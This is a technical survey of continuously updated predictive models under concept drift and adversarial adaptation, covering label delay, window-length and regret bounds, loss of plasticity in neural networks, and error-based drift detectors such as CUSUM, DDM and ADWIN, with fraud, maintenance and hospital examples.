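# The limits of continuously updated predictive models under drift and adversarial adaptation

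## Continuously updated models and the ways their data change

A predictive model uses known facts, such as the amount, shop and hour of a card payment, to estimate something not yet known, such as whether the payment is fraudulent. Most such models learn from past cases, and their builders assume that future cases will be similar. In many uses that assumption eventually fails, as customers change their habits, machines age, hospitals switch to new equipment, and thieves look for whatever the model misses. Operators therefore keep updating the model while it is in use. Gama et al. (2013), a standard survey of the field, calls this adaptive learning.

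A continuously updated model receives cases as a stream, in time order, and must predict each outcome before anyone knows it. The true outcome, once known, is the case's label. Updates always lag behind changes, because a model can learn a change only after it appears in the data, and the labels that reveal it often arrive late. In fraud and computer security, some people look for this lag and exploit it.

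### Three settings

A payment fraud model estimates the probability that each transaction is fraudulent, often while the customer waits. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), written at the travel company Booking.com, describes two sources of labels. Fraud investigators settle a case in minutes to days, while notifications from outside parties such as card issuers take days to weeks. Investigators can check only a small share of payments. For the rest, the bank depends on customers to notice and report theft, but some rarely read their statements (*On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues*, 2022).

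Predictive maintenance models use signals such as vibration or temperature to estimate whether a machine part will fail soon, or how much working life it has left. The label is the failure itself, or what a technician finds on opening the machine, and either may come months later. If the crew replaces a part early, no one learns when it would have failed. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) explain in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that the readings may change because the process has changed, or because the surroundings or the sensors have. A change in the process may be the fault that the operator wants to detect, so a model that adapts to every change can come to treat a worn bearing as normal.

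In patient monitoring, the model estimates the risk that a hospital patient will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), die, or be readmitted soon after discharge. Clinicians supply most of the labels through their diagnoses and records. A sepsis diagnosis may be firm within hours or days, but a readmission label isn't available until the follow-up period ends. The same clinicians use the prediction when treating the patient, so the label partly reflects their treatment.

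### The update cycle

Every case passes through the same steps. The model makes a prediction from the inputs, X. A person or an automatic rule acts on the prediction, for example by blocking a payment, replacing a pump or calling a doctor. The label, Y, may arrive later. A test then compares recent predictions with their labels, or recent inputs with older ones, to see whether the data have changed. The operator updates the model or leaves it alone, and whichever version is in place makes the next prediction.

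Textbook versions of the cycle are shorter. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give a general algorithm that starts with a classifier trained on an initial labelled set. For each new case, the algorithm makes a prediction, computes a measure of change such as the error rate, and compares it with a threshold. If the measure exceeds the threshold, the algorithm retrains the classifier on a buffer of recent cases and empties the buffer. The algorithm has no step for acting on the prediction, and if the measure is the error rate, it needs the label immediately after the prediction. Neither simplification holds in the three settings. Verification latency, the time between a prediction and its label, can hide a change for weeks, and the action taken on a prediction can determine whether its label ever arrives (the problem of selective labels).

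Operators also have to decide when to update a model. Updating after every labelled case keeps it as current as the labels allow, but *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024), a study with authors at the French banking group BPCE, lists drawbacks. Such a model needs many examples before it learns a pattern correctly, and researchers have fewer established methods for correcting its biases or interpreting it. These models are usually recommended because they need not store old data, but that advantage shrinks when labels are late, because the operator must keep every case until its label arrives.

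Scheduled retraining, for example nightly or monthly, gathers labelled cases into a batch and then fits a new model or extends the old one. Someone has to choose the batch size, and the newest cases don't affect the model until the batch is complete. However, each retraining produces a fixed version that a person can inspect before it goes live, which Amekoe and colleagues give as one reason industry uses this approach so widely. Computing power seldom limits retraining in online commerce, where, according to Tax and colleagues, firms have the resources to retrain daily.

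The remaining option is to retrain only when a test detects a change in the data. This saves computation and produces fewer new versions of the model, but it depends on how well the test works. The test may never detect a slow change, and a false alarm can lead the operator to replace a model that was still good. An operator can also combine scheduled retraining with alarms, for example by retraining every week and again after an alarm.

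### What changes

In this literature a "concept" is the joint distribution P(X,Y), the probability of each combination of inputs and label. Concept drift is any change in that distribution over time. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, split it into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) is the frequency of each kind of case, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome for a given kind of case. Virtual drift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Real drift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same kind of case now needs a different prediction. P(X) and P(Y|X) often change together.

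For example, a bank might handle 10,000 payments a day, some online and the rest in shops, and use a simple model that flags every online payment for a check.

| State of the stream | Online payments | Frauds online | Frauds in shops | Frauds flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 2,000 | 40 (2.0%) | 8 (0.1%) | 40 of 48 |
| Virtual drift: online shopping has doubled | 4,000 | 80 (2.0%) | 6 (0.1%) | 80 of 86 |
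| Sudden real drift: the day after | 2,000 | 8 (0.4%) | 40 (0.5%) | 8 of 48 |
| Gradual real drift: halfway through | 2,000 | 24 (1.2%) | 24 (0.3%) | 24 of 48 |
| Recurring real drift: the first pattern is back | 2,000 | 40 (2.0%) | 8 (0.1%) | 40 of 48 |

When online shopping doubles, the bank has twice as many alerts to check and daily frauds rise from 48 to 86, but the model's rule still works because each online payment is as likely to be fraudulent as before. Under sudden real drift, thieves move from online payments to physical shops. The mix of payments and the daily total of 48 frauds stay the same, so a bank that monitored only those two numbers would notice nothing, even though its model now flags only one in six frauds, down from five in six.

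The two kinds of drift also call for different repairs. After real drift, old cases mislead the model, and the usual advice is to discard them and retrain. After virtual drift, old cases may still be valid, and *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) argues against a reset then, because it discards examples that would still help. Virtual drift can still make a fitted model unreliable, because the model may receive many cases of a kind that was rare in its training data. The flagging rule in the table avoids this problem because it is crude enough to work at any mix of payments.

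Drift also follows different patterns over time. In sudden drift, the new distribution replaces the old one at a single point. Hinder and colleagues define gradual drift as a transition in which cases come from both distributions with shifting probabilities, and incremental drift as a smooth change in the distribution itself. In recurring drift, an old distribution returns. Fraud has all of these patterns. Tax and colleagues observe that a new release of a payment page tends to change the data at once, that fraudsters shift gradually from attacks that fail to attacks that succeed, and that they occasionally retry old attacks to see whether the system still catches them. The last row of the table shows why recurring drift is a problem for a model that keeps updating. The old rule is right again only because the bank did not change it. If the bank had meanwhile retrained its model to flag shop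 payments instead, the model would now flag 8 of the 48 frauds.

Not everyone counts the return of a seasonal pattern as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the word for changes that nobody can foresee, and treats hot summers and cold winters as part of the concept. The disagreement is largely about how the inputs are defined. P(Y|X) can stay constant all year if X includes the date, but the same year contains recurring real drift if X leaves it out.

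Sorting actual changes into these classes is harder than it looks from the table. Khan and Sadaoui use card fraud as an example of both kinds, classing holiday spending as real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift. The reverse seems more natural, though holiday spending is a mixed case. Suppose that in December genuine customers start to buy expensive goods late at night, while fraudsters behave as before. Bayes' rule gives P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X). If Y is fraud and X is a late, expensive purchase, the numerator stays the same and the denominator grows, so each such purchase is less likely to be fraudulent than before.

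### Why it changes

Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that two changes can look alike in P(X,Y) and still need different responses. In one of their examples, sicker patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases rises, the recorded association between treatment and recovery may change, even though the treatment has the same effect on a given patient as before. A model without a measure of severity will adapt to the new association as if the treatment itself had changed.

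How much updating can achieve depends mainly on whether the source of the change responds to the model. Many sources don't. Bearings wear, a laboratory introduces a new test, and the population ages. Tax and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a firm improves its fraud check at login and so changes which customers reach the separate check at payment. These changes would happen whatever the model predicted. Once enough labels have arrived under the new conditions, a retrained model can be right until the next change, so the limit on updating is how fast conditions change relative to how fast labels arrive.

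Some changes come from people who act on the predictions in good faith. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) contrasts two hospital models. In one, a warning of likely readmission leads to follow-up care that prevents the readmission. In the other, a forecast of death leads the team to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. This is called performative prediction, because the prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Retraining then does more than catch up with changes in the data, because each new version changes what the staff do, which changes the next batch of labels. The forecast of death came true partly because people believed it, so a good score is not reassuring by itself.

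Opponents want the model to fail. Tax and colleagues write that when a system blocks an attack, the fraudster is likely to modify the attack until it gets through, so fraud models face drift almost constantly. Changing one's behaviour so that the current model misclassifies it is called evasion. An opponent may also try poisoning, which means supplying data that will corrupt a later version. After an update closes one gap, opponents look for another, so the operator can't expect any version to stay right. But an update can make the next attack take more time or money to find. Fraudsters are also constrained because they can influence the model's inputs only through what they do on the platform.

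Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, class both clinicians' and fraudsters' responses as performative drift, because in both cases the next distribution depends on the model now in use. This describes the mechanism fairly but leaves out that the clinician and the hospital want the same outcome, while the fraudster and the bank do not, which affects what the operator can hope for from the next version. Gower-Winter and colleagues also point out that ordinary drift detectors cannot tell whether the model caused the drift. They propose an experiment that replaces the model's predictions for some cases with a fixed pattern, switches the pattern at intervals, and uses a statistical test to check whether similar cases become more or less common in response. A bank or hospital that tried this would be giving arbitrary predictions to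 real customers or patients, which limits where it could be used.

### Testing in time order

The usual way to test a model is to shuffle past cases, train on some and test on the others. With a stream, this can mean training a model on data from March and testing it on data from February. *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) rules out such sampling because the order of the cases is not independent of the distribution, and both the distribution and the model change over time. The alternative, called prequential evaluation (from "predictive sequential"), uses every case first for testing and then for training. The model predicts the case, the label arrives, the evaluator records the error, and only then may the model learn from the case. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) traces the method to work by Dawid in 1984. The resulting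 score measures the whole procedure, including the rule for updating, rather than any single version of the model.

A plain average over all cases reacts slowly. Suppose that a model errs on 1% of its first 100,000 cases and on 10% of the next 1,000. The average error is then still only about 1.1%. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, therefore defend scores that forget. One way is to average over a window of the most recent cases, which in this example would show 10% if the window held 1,000. Another is a fading factor α between 0 and 1. If e is the error on the newest case, the score becomes

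new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × e

so that the influence of each case shrinks by the factor α with every later one. The memory of such a score is roughly 1/(1 − α) cases, or 100 cases for α = 0.99.

When labels arrive late, the test has to score the prediction the model made when the case arrived, which *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) calls the arrival prediction. Suppose that a payment arrives on 1 March and its label on 20 March. By 20 March the model may have learned from other frauds by the same gang, and it would do better on the payment than it did when the bank had to decide. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) describes a variant called continuous re-evaluation, which also scores the later predictions the model makes while the label is pending. Amekoe and colleagues find that sensible for flight data but impractical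 for fraud, where the system cannot keep requesting new predictions on the same payment. Cases that never receive labels are left out of the score, and Prati and de Faria warn that this can bias the score if the model's own decisions determined which cases those were.

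## How much of the past a model should keep

An average over recent cases follows a change sooner than an average over all cases, but it is noisier. Operators face the same tradeoff when they choose the window, the set of recent cases used to train the model. A model trained on last week's payments reflects current fraud but has few examples to learn from, while one trained on three years of payments has plenty, including some of fraud that no longer happens. Theorists have worked out how the best window length depends on the speed of drift, and how much error remains even at that length.

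### The window trade-off

The calculation uses the number of cases in the window, r, the complexity of the model, d, and the drift rate, Δ. Complexity is measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that models of this type can label in every possible way. A linear rule with nine inputs has d = 10. The drift rate is the most that the distribution can change from one case to the next. If Δ is 0.00001, the probability of any event, such as a case being a fraudulent online payment, can change by at most 0.001 percentage points between neighbouring cases.

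Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, split the error of a model trained on the window into two parts. The statistical error exists because r cases are only a sample, and it shrinks roughly as √(d/r). The drift error exists because the sample is out of date. The oldest case in the window may come from a distribution that differs from today's by almost rΔ. With constants dropped, the sum is

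error ≈ √(d/r) + rΔ

where "error" means the excess over the best model of the same type for today's distribution. To find the best window, take the slope of this sum with respect to r, which is Δ − ½√d × r^(−3/2), and set it to zero. The result is

best r = (√d / 2Δ)^(2/3)

At the best window length, the statistical error is exactly twice the drift error, and the total error is about 1.9 × (dΔ)^(1/3). For d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the best window is about 2,900 cases.

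| Window (cases) | Statistical error | Drift error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.001 | 0.317 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 2,900 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 30,000 | 0.018 | 0.300 | 0.318 |

A window of 30,000 cases does as badly here as a window of 100. If the drift rate is 100 times higher, the best window shrinks to about 136 cases and the error rises to about 0.41. This error grows with the cube root of the drift rate, so halving it by slowing the drift would require cutting the drift rate to an eighth.

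These numbers show how error scales, but an operator shouldn't use them to choose a window length. For the bank with 10,000 payments a day, Δ = 0.00001 means that the probability of some event could move by 0.1 in a single day, which is very fast. If the same movement took a month, the best window would be about 28,000 payments, or just under three days, and the error would be about 0.03. But only 48 of the bank's 10,000 daily payments are fraudulent, so a guarantee of 3% error is useless when a model that never flags anything is wrong on less than 0.5% of payments. And when labels take weeks to arrive, most payments in a three-day window are still unlabeled.

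### The lower bound

No other way of choosing or weighting past cases can do much better against the worst drift that a given Δ allows. Barve and Long, in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (1996), proved that a learner can guarantee an excess error of ε only if the drift rate is at most of order ε³/d. Solving for ε gives (dΔ)^(1/3) again. Their algorithm needed drift slower by a factor of log(1/ε), but Long later closed this gap, so the upper and lower bounds now match except for constants.

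Barve and Long also studied an easier problem, in which the labels have no noise and the correct rule never changes, so only the inputs drift. Any algorithm that fits all its examples then reaches an error of ε if the drift rate Δ is of order ε²/(d log(1/ε)). Apart from the logarithm, the error grows as (dΔ)^(1/2), which for d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001 is 0.01, compared with 0.046 for (dΔ)^(1/3). This drift is purely virtual, and the result supports the usual advice to keep old cases after virtual drift.

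A lower bound of this type describes the worst case, and the drift rate alone can make a stream look much harder to learn than it is. *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives an example that is easy to adapt to payments. Suppose that 99.9% of payments always have the same mix of ten types, and that the remaining 0.1% keep moving from type to type. The drift rate can then be as high as 0.001, for which the formula above gives an error of 0.41. But the changes don't accumulate, because every past distribution is within 0.001 of today's. A long window is therefore safe, and the error can fall to the order of 0.001.

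The distance between past and present therefore matters more than the size of each step. Mazzetto and Upfal replace the constant Δ with a list of limits on drift, one for each point in the past, and prove matching upper and lower bounds for any such list without abrupt jumps. If the distance from the present grows only with the square root of the number of cases, as it might when a distribution wanders instead of moving steadily in one direction, the error scales with Δ^(1/2) instead of Δ^(1/3). They also show that under steady drift, the average error over the whole stream obeys the same cube-root limit as the error at a single moment, so a learner can't avoid the limit by doing well most of the time.

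### Choosing a window without knowing the drift rate

Operators rarely know Δ, and they can't simply measure the drift, because each distribution in the sequence may supply only one case. A single sudden change is also enough to make Δ useless. If the distribution jumps by 0.5 once and otherwise stays still, Δ has to be 0.5, and the formula gives a window of two cases, although the sensible window is everything since the jump.

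The adaptive method of Mazzetto and Upfal avoids measuring the drift. It starts with the newest case and tests whether to double the window. At each stage, it compares the newest r cases with the newest 2r by calculating the error rate of every model of the chosen type on both sets and taking the largest difference. If this difference is at most four times the statistical error expected from r cases, the method doubles the window and repeats the comparison. If the difference is larger, the older cases must come from a noticeably different distribution, so the method keeps only the newest r.

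Suppose a sudden change 90,000 cases ago cut one rule's accuracy from 95% to 45%, and no other rule's accuracy moved by more. With d = 10, the method accepts every window up to 65,536 cases. The next window, of 131,072 cases, includes 41,072 from before the change, or 31%. The rule's error rate is about 0.16 higher on the smaller window than on the larger, while chance would explain a difference of only about 0.05 (four times √(10/65,536)). The method therefore stops and trains on 65,536 of the 90,000 cases since the change.

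Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with high probability, the method's error is within a constant factor of the best window's error, apart from a term that grows extremely slowly with the window. This answered a question Hanneke and Yang posed in 2019. If there is no drift, the method keeps at least half the history and loses almost no accuracy.

The constant factor matters in practice, though. Suppose the same change happened only 1,000 cases ago. When the method compares 1,024 cases with 2,048, the rule's error rate differs by about 0.24, but the threshold is now about 0.40, so the method accepts the larger window. At later doublings the difference shrinks faster than the threshold, and the method ends up training on almost the entire history, nearly all of it out of date. This is consistent with the theorem, because the proof multiplies the statistical error by 21. For d = 10 that product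 stays above 1 until the window holds about 4,400 cases, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful for smaller windows. Two of its assumptions are also hard to meet in real streams. The cases must be independent, but one gang may produce hundreds of linked payments. The largest difference over all models of the chosen type must also be computable, and for many types it is hard to compute.

Part of the problem is that the threshold is set for the worst case. Mazzetto (2024) points out in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* that the earlier method, when used to estimate how often each of k categories occurs, requires k to be fixed and known in advance. An online retailer can't meet this requirement because its range of products keeps changing. The earlier method also treats all k categories as equally common, so it greatly overestimates the statistical error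 when most sales come from a few products. Mazzetto's version estimates this error from the sales data and doesn't require k. However, it applies only to estimating frequencies, and he suggests but doesn't show that the same proof could extend to other learning problems.

### Regret

Window theory assumes that cases are random and that their distribution changes by limited amounts. An opponent who chooses the next case deliberately can violate both assumptions. Regret theory requires neither. As Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) explains, the cases may arrive in any order from any source, even a hostile one, and the learner is evaluated only by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of some comparison strategy on the same cases.

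Write f_t(x) for the loss that model x would suffer on case t, and x_t for the model the learner actually used. Over T cases,

static regret = Σ f_t(x_t) − min over x of Σ f_t(x)

dynamic regret = Σ f_t(x_t) − Σ f_t(u_t)

Static regret compares the learner with the single fixed model that would have done best over the whole period. Dynamic regret compares it with a sequence u_1, …, u_T in which the model may change at every case.

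Static and dynamic regret can differ widely. In the bank example, a rule that flags online payments misses 8 frauds a day under the first pattern and 40 a day after the thieves move to shops. A rule that flags shop payments does the reverse. If the move comes halfway through a period of 200 days, either fixed rule misses 4,800 of the 9,600 frauds. A bank that also misses 4,800 therefore has zero static regret, despite missing half of all frauds. Its dynamic regret is 3,200 when measured against a strategy that switches rules on the day of the change and misses 1,600.

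So low regret does not imply low error. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity*, make the same point about static regret, which is informative only if some fixed model does reasonably well throughout. In a changing environment, perhaps none does. A more demanding comparison is not necessarily better. Some researchers compare the learner with the best model for each individual case, chosen after the fact, but Zhao and colleagues object that this rewards fitting noise. For a single fraudulent payment, the best model may be one that calls every payment fraudulent, and no bank should want to match it. Both formulas also hold the sequence of cases fixed, although a different model might have provoked different attacks from an opponent. A separate measure, policy regret, accounts for this.

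### The price of following a moving target

A learner can't keep up with every possible comparison sequence, so the guarantees depend on how much the sequence moves. The usual measure is the path length,

P = Σ ‖u_t − u_(t−1)‖

which adds up the distances between successive models in the sequence. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, proved that for any algorithm and any permitted path length there are cases on which the dynamic regret is at least of order √(T(1+P)). They also gave an algorithm that achieves this order. Both results assume convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no false minimum where training could get stuck) and model parameters that stay within a bounded range.

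Dividing by T gives the average regret per case, √((1+P)/T). If the best model never changes, P is zero, and the average falls from 0.01 after 10,000 cases to 0.001 after a million. If P grows in proportion to T, say as 0.01 × T, the average is about 0.1 after both 10,000 cases and a million, so more data no longer helps. The result from window theory is similar, since the error (dΔ)^(1/3) doesn't depend on the length of the history either. A learner can approach the comparison strategy's performance only if P grows more slowly than T, which requires drift to become rarer or smaller over time. There is little reason to expect this when the drift comes from wear, fashion or fraud.

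Simpler algorithms have weaker guarantees when the best parameters move. In online gradient descent, the learner adjusts the model's parameters after each case by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. A large step makes the model follow recent cases closely, much as a short window does. With the step size that suits unchanging data, the bound on total regret is only of order √T × (1+P). For a million cases and a path length of 100, that bounds average regret at about 0.10, compared with 0.01 for the optimal order. The right step size would close the gap, but it depends on P, which nobody knows beforehand.

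Zhang and colleagues deal with this by running several copies of gradient descent side by side, each with twice the step size of the one before. Eleven copies are enough for a million cases. The algorithm, called Ader, uses a weighted average of their models and shifts weight towards the copies with lower losses so far. Like the doubling window, it handles an unknown rate of change by trying a short list of candidates and using the data to choose among them.

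*An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (Jacobsen and Orabona, 2024) proves that no algorithm can, in general, guarantee regret based on the sum of the best model's squared steps instead of its path length. Such a guarantee would be much stronger under slow drift. If the best model moves by 0.01 at each of a million cases, the path length is 10,000 but the sum of the squared steps is only 100, and the guaranteed average regret would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. The proof joins the T comparison models end to end into one very long fixed model, which turns dynamic regret into static regret, so known lower bounds apply. The paper does obtain a weaker guarantee, based on the squared steps between local averages of the comparison sequence.

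The regret bound is lower for easy problems. When the losses are smooth, Zhao and colleagues replace T in the bound by a quantity that is small if either the losses change little from case to case or the comparison strategy has a low total loss. With a million cases, a path length of 100 and a total comparison loss of 1,000, the bound drops from about 10,000 to about 330, constants aside. An operator benefits most where some slowly changing model would have been nearly right all along, which is hard to know in advance.

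All these results assume the learner can find out how a slightly different model would have done on the same case, which is often impossible. A spam filter, for example, gets users' reactions only to the messages it lets through. *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (Liu, Baudry and colleagues, 2025) studies a harsh version of the problem, in which the learner sees only a noisy value for the loss of the action it took. The paper's best guarantee in terms of path length, for general convex losses, is of order P^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With P = 1,000 and a million cases, that means an average of about 0.1, compared with 0.03 when the learner sees the full loss. The algorithm that achieves this guarantee is too slow to run on large problems, and P must be known to tune it.

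### What updating can damage in neural networks

The theory so far assumes that a learner can keep, weight or drop past data at will. This assumption fits poorly when an operator keeps training the same neural network. Each update starts from the network's current weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions), so earlier training leaves traces whichever window of data the operator chooses.

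The better-known damage is forgetting. When the network trains on new cases, it changes weights that it also used for older patterns, and if the new data contains no cases of the older kind, training does not correct the resulting errors. This matters only if the old pattern returns. Fraudsters retry old attacks, for example, and a machine may go back to an operating mode that it uses for only a few weeks a year. Dynamic regret does not capture the benefit of remembering, because the path length counts a return to an earlier model as a move as long as the original departure.

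A common remedy is replay, in which the operator stores some old cases and mixes them into each update. Replay selectively lengthens the window, so the same trade-off applies. It preserves patterns that may return, but after real drift some stored labels train the network to give the wrong answer. Any cases that an opponent has planted also stay in the training data longer.

Besides forgetting old patterns, a network can gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn new ones. Storing old knowledge more carefully doesn't fix this. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, had noticed that early training could harm later learning and called this "primacy bias". According to *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), earlier results suggested a general problem, but none had demonstrated it directly in continual learning.

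Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues give the main demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), of which the 2023 paper is an early version. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a sequence of thousands of learning tasks and trained the same network on one after another. They measured how well the network learned each new task, regardless of how much it remembered of the old ones. With standard training methods, its ability to learn declined over the sequence, in some cases severely. The loss appeared across many variations of the network and the learning algorithm, and in reinforcement learning, so a badly chosen setting is unlikely to explain it.

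Dohare and colleagues call their repair continual backpropagation. It trains the network in the usual way but also repeatedly gives random new values to a small fraction of the units that contribute least. In their experiments, this kept the network able to learn for as long as they ran it. They conclude that gradient descent alone is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random component.

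It is less clear how far this applies to the three settings. The experiments switched abruptly between photograph tasks thousands of times, which is harsher than what most banks or hospitals put a model through. In slides on the work, Sutton, Dohare and colleagues also limit the claim to standard methods without replay buffers, though they regard the need for such buffers as an admission that those methods fail. The experiments show that repeated training can leave a network less able to learn, but not how many months of updates a fraud model could take before that happens.

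Researchers haven't settled on what causes loss of plasticity. One candidate is dormant units, which output almost nothing for any input. Training adjusts a unit according to its effect on the output, so a unit with no effect receives no correction and stays dormant. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites this explanation alongside others based on the curvature of the loss and on a "spectral collapse" in the network. One of the works it cites, from 2025, tries to unify the curvature account with the effect of noise in training. If dormant units are the cause, the obvious treatment is to reset them. The 2026 paper also cites "regenerative regularization", a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their initial values during ordinary training. If such a penalty is enough, the continual random resets that Dohare and colleagues call for may not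 be necessary. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) tackles both problems together, as a practical system must, because resetting a unit so that it can learn again may also erase something the network had learned.

An operator can avoid the wear by training a new network from random weights at each update, using a stored window of cases. The new network inherits no dormant units and learns only from the cases in the window. Online commerce firms, which can retrain daily according to Tax and colleagues, can usually do this. It is harder for a pump sensor with little memory, or for a network so large that a full training run takes weeks.

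## Detecting drift from a model's errors

An operator who retrains only after an alarm needs a test for change, and the most direct tests track the model's errors. Suppose drift raises a model's error rate from 5% to 8%. A few extra errors could be bad luck, so any test has to wait until there are too many to attribute to chance. Most such tests assume that labels arrive immediately, which *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) calls over-optimistic. The delays below are measured in labelled cases, so late labels add to them.

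### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

Page proposed the CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum") in 1954. It keeps a score, W, that measures the evidence for a change. If p is the old error rate and q the suspected new one, the score after case n is

W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + Z_n)

where Z_n is ln(q/p) if the model was wrong and ln((1−q)/(1−p)) if it was right. The test raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. For a rise from 5% to 8%, each error adds 0.470 and each correct prediction subtracts 0.032. Before the change the steps average −0.007, so the score keeps returning to zero. After it they average +0.008, and the score climbs.

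CUSUM's weakness is that someone must choose q, the error rate it is designed to detect, in advance. If q is 8% but the error rate rises only to 6%, the test's steps still average slightly below zero, so only a chance run of errors will trigger an alarm.

The Page-Hinkley test, which doesn't need q, adds up the amount by which each error (1 or 0) exceeds the average error so far, minus a small tolerance δ. It raises an alarm when the total rises more than λ above its lowest point. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) gives the expected delay after a sudden rise of Δe in the error rate as about λ/(Δe − δ). With λ = 50 and δ = 0.005, a rise of three percentage points takes about 2,000 cases to detect. A rise of less than half a percentage point is within the tolerance, so the total tends to fall. Slow drift is also hard to detect, because the average error rises along with the errors that the test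 compares with it.

The same formula shows how a model that repairs itself can hide drift from an outside monitor. An adaptive random forest, for example, is a set of decision trees, each with its own detector, and it replaces a tree as soon as that tree's detector confirms a change. If the forest recovers after 500 cases, the excess errors stop long before the Page-Hinkley total reaches 50, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the data changed.

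### DDM

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and others published in 2004, compares the model's error rate with its lowest past level. After t cases with error rate p, the standard deviation of that rate is s = √(p(1−p)/t). DDM keeps the values p_min and s_min from when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3s_min. The operator can start storing cases at the warning, so that some recent data is ready if the alarm follows.

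DDM takes a plain average of errors over all cases since its last reset, so it reacts more slowly as cases accumulate. Ignoring random variation, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% takes about 1,700 cases to trigger the alarm after 10,000 stable cases, and about 15,000 after a million. A later version, RDDM, discards old cases to reduce this delay. Khan and Sadaoui report that it detects more drifts than DDM, and detects them earlier.

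### ADWIN

ADWIN ("adaptive windowing"), by Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), keeps a window of recent errors and tries different ways to cut it into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than

ε = √( ½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ) )

the test reports drift and drops the older part. Here n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ now stands for the permitted chance of a false alarm. While nothing changes, the window grows and the test becomes more sensitive. This resembles the doubling window of Mazzetto and Upfal, but ADWIN checks only the error rate of the model in use.

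The threshold is designed to hold at any error rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest, so it is higher than necessary when errors are rare. With δ = 0.002 and 100,000 older cases at a 5% error rate, ADWIN needs about 12,000 new cases at 8% to detect the change. With only 10,000 older cases, the observed difference of three points never exceeds ε, however many new cases arrive. Widely used software therefore uses a threshold based on the observed variance, which detects changes much sooner. Gradual drift is still hard to detect with either threshold because both parts of the window mix old and new cases.

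*Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) presents ADWIN's rigorous guarantee on false positives as a strength, but the guarantee applies to each check separately. If ADWIN checks after every case with δ = 0.002, the guarantee alone would permit an average of one false alarm every 500 cases.

### The shortest possible delay

A lower threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 how good this trade-off can be. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, describe his result. Let γ be the average number of cases before a false alarm when nothing changes. Lorden measured delay in the worst case, over every possible moment of change and everything the test might have seen before it. As γ grows, the smallest achievable delay approaches

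ln γ / D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new error distribution from the old one. For errors that are simply right or wrong,

D = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p))

D is the average step of the CUSUM score after the change, or the evidence that one labelled case supplies. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the bound by noting that a false-alarm budget of γ requires ln γ units of evidence, and each case supplies D units.

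To show that CUSUM reaches this limit, Lorden imagined starting a new test at every case, with each test adding up the evidence since its own start and raising an alarm at ln γ. If nothing changes, each test has at most a 1/γ chance of ever raising an alarm. Lorden proved that the first alarm from any of them then takes at least γ cases on average. CUSUM is equivalent to this collection of tests because its score is the largest of their totals. Proving that no other test can do better is harder. Lorden also found that, for a broad family of distributions, a test that estimates an unknown q as it goes reaches the same limit.

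If the error rate rises from 5% to 8%, D is 0.0081. With one false alarm per 100,000 cases, ln γ is 11.5, and the formula gives a delay of about 1,425 labelled cases.

Lorden's limit describes very rare false alarms, and it overstates the delay at this setting. A CUSUM threshold of 11.5 would put false alarms more than ten million cases apart. A threshold of about 6.4 is enough for one false alarm per 100,000 cases, and the average delay is then about 690 cases if the score is treated as a random walk that can't go below zero. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, as *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) notes. DDM, ADWIN or any other test of the same independent errors therefore can't improve on this in the worst case.

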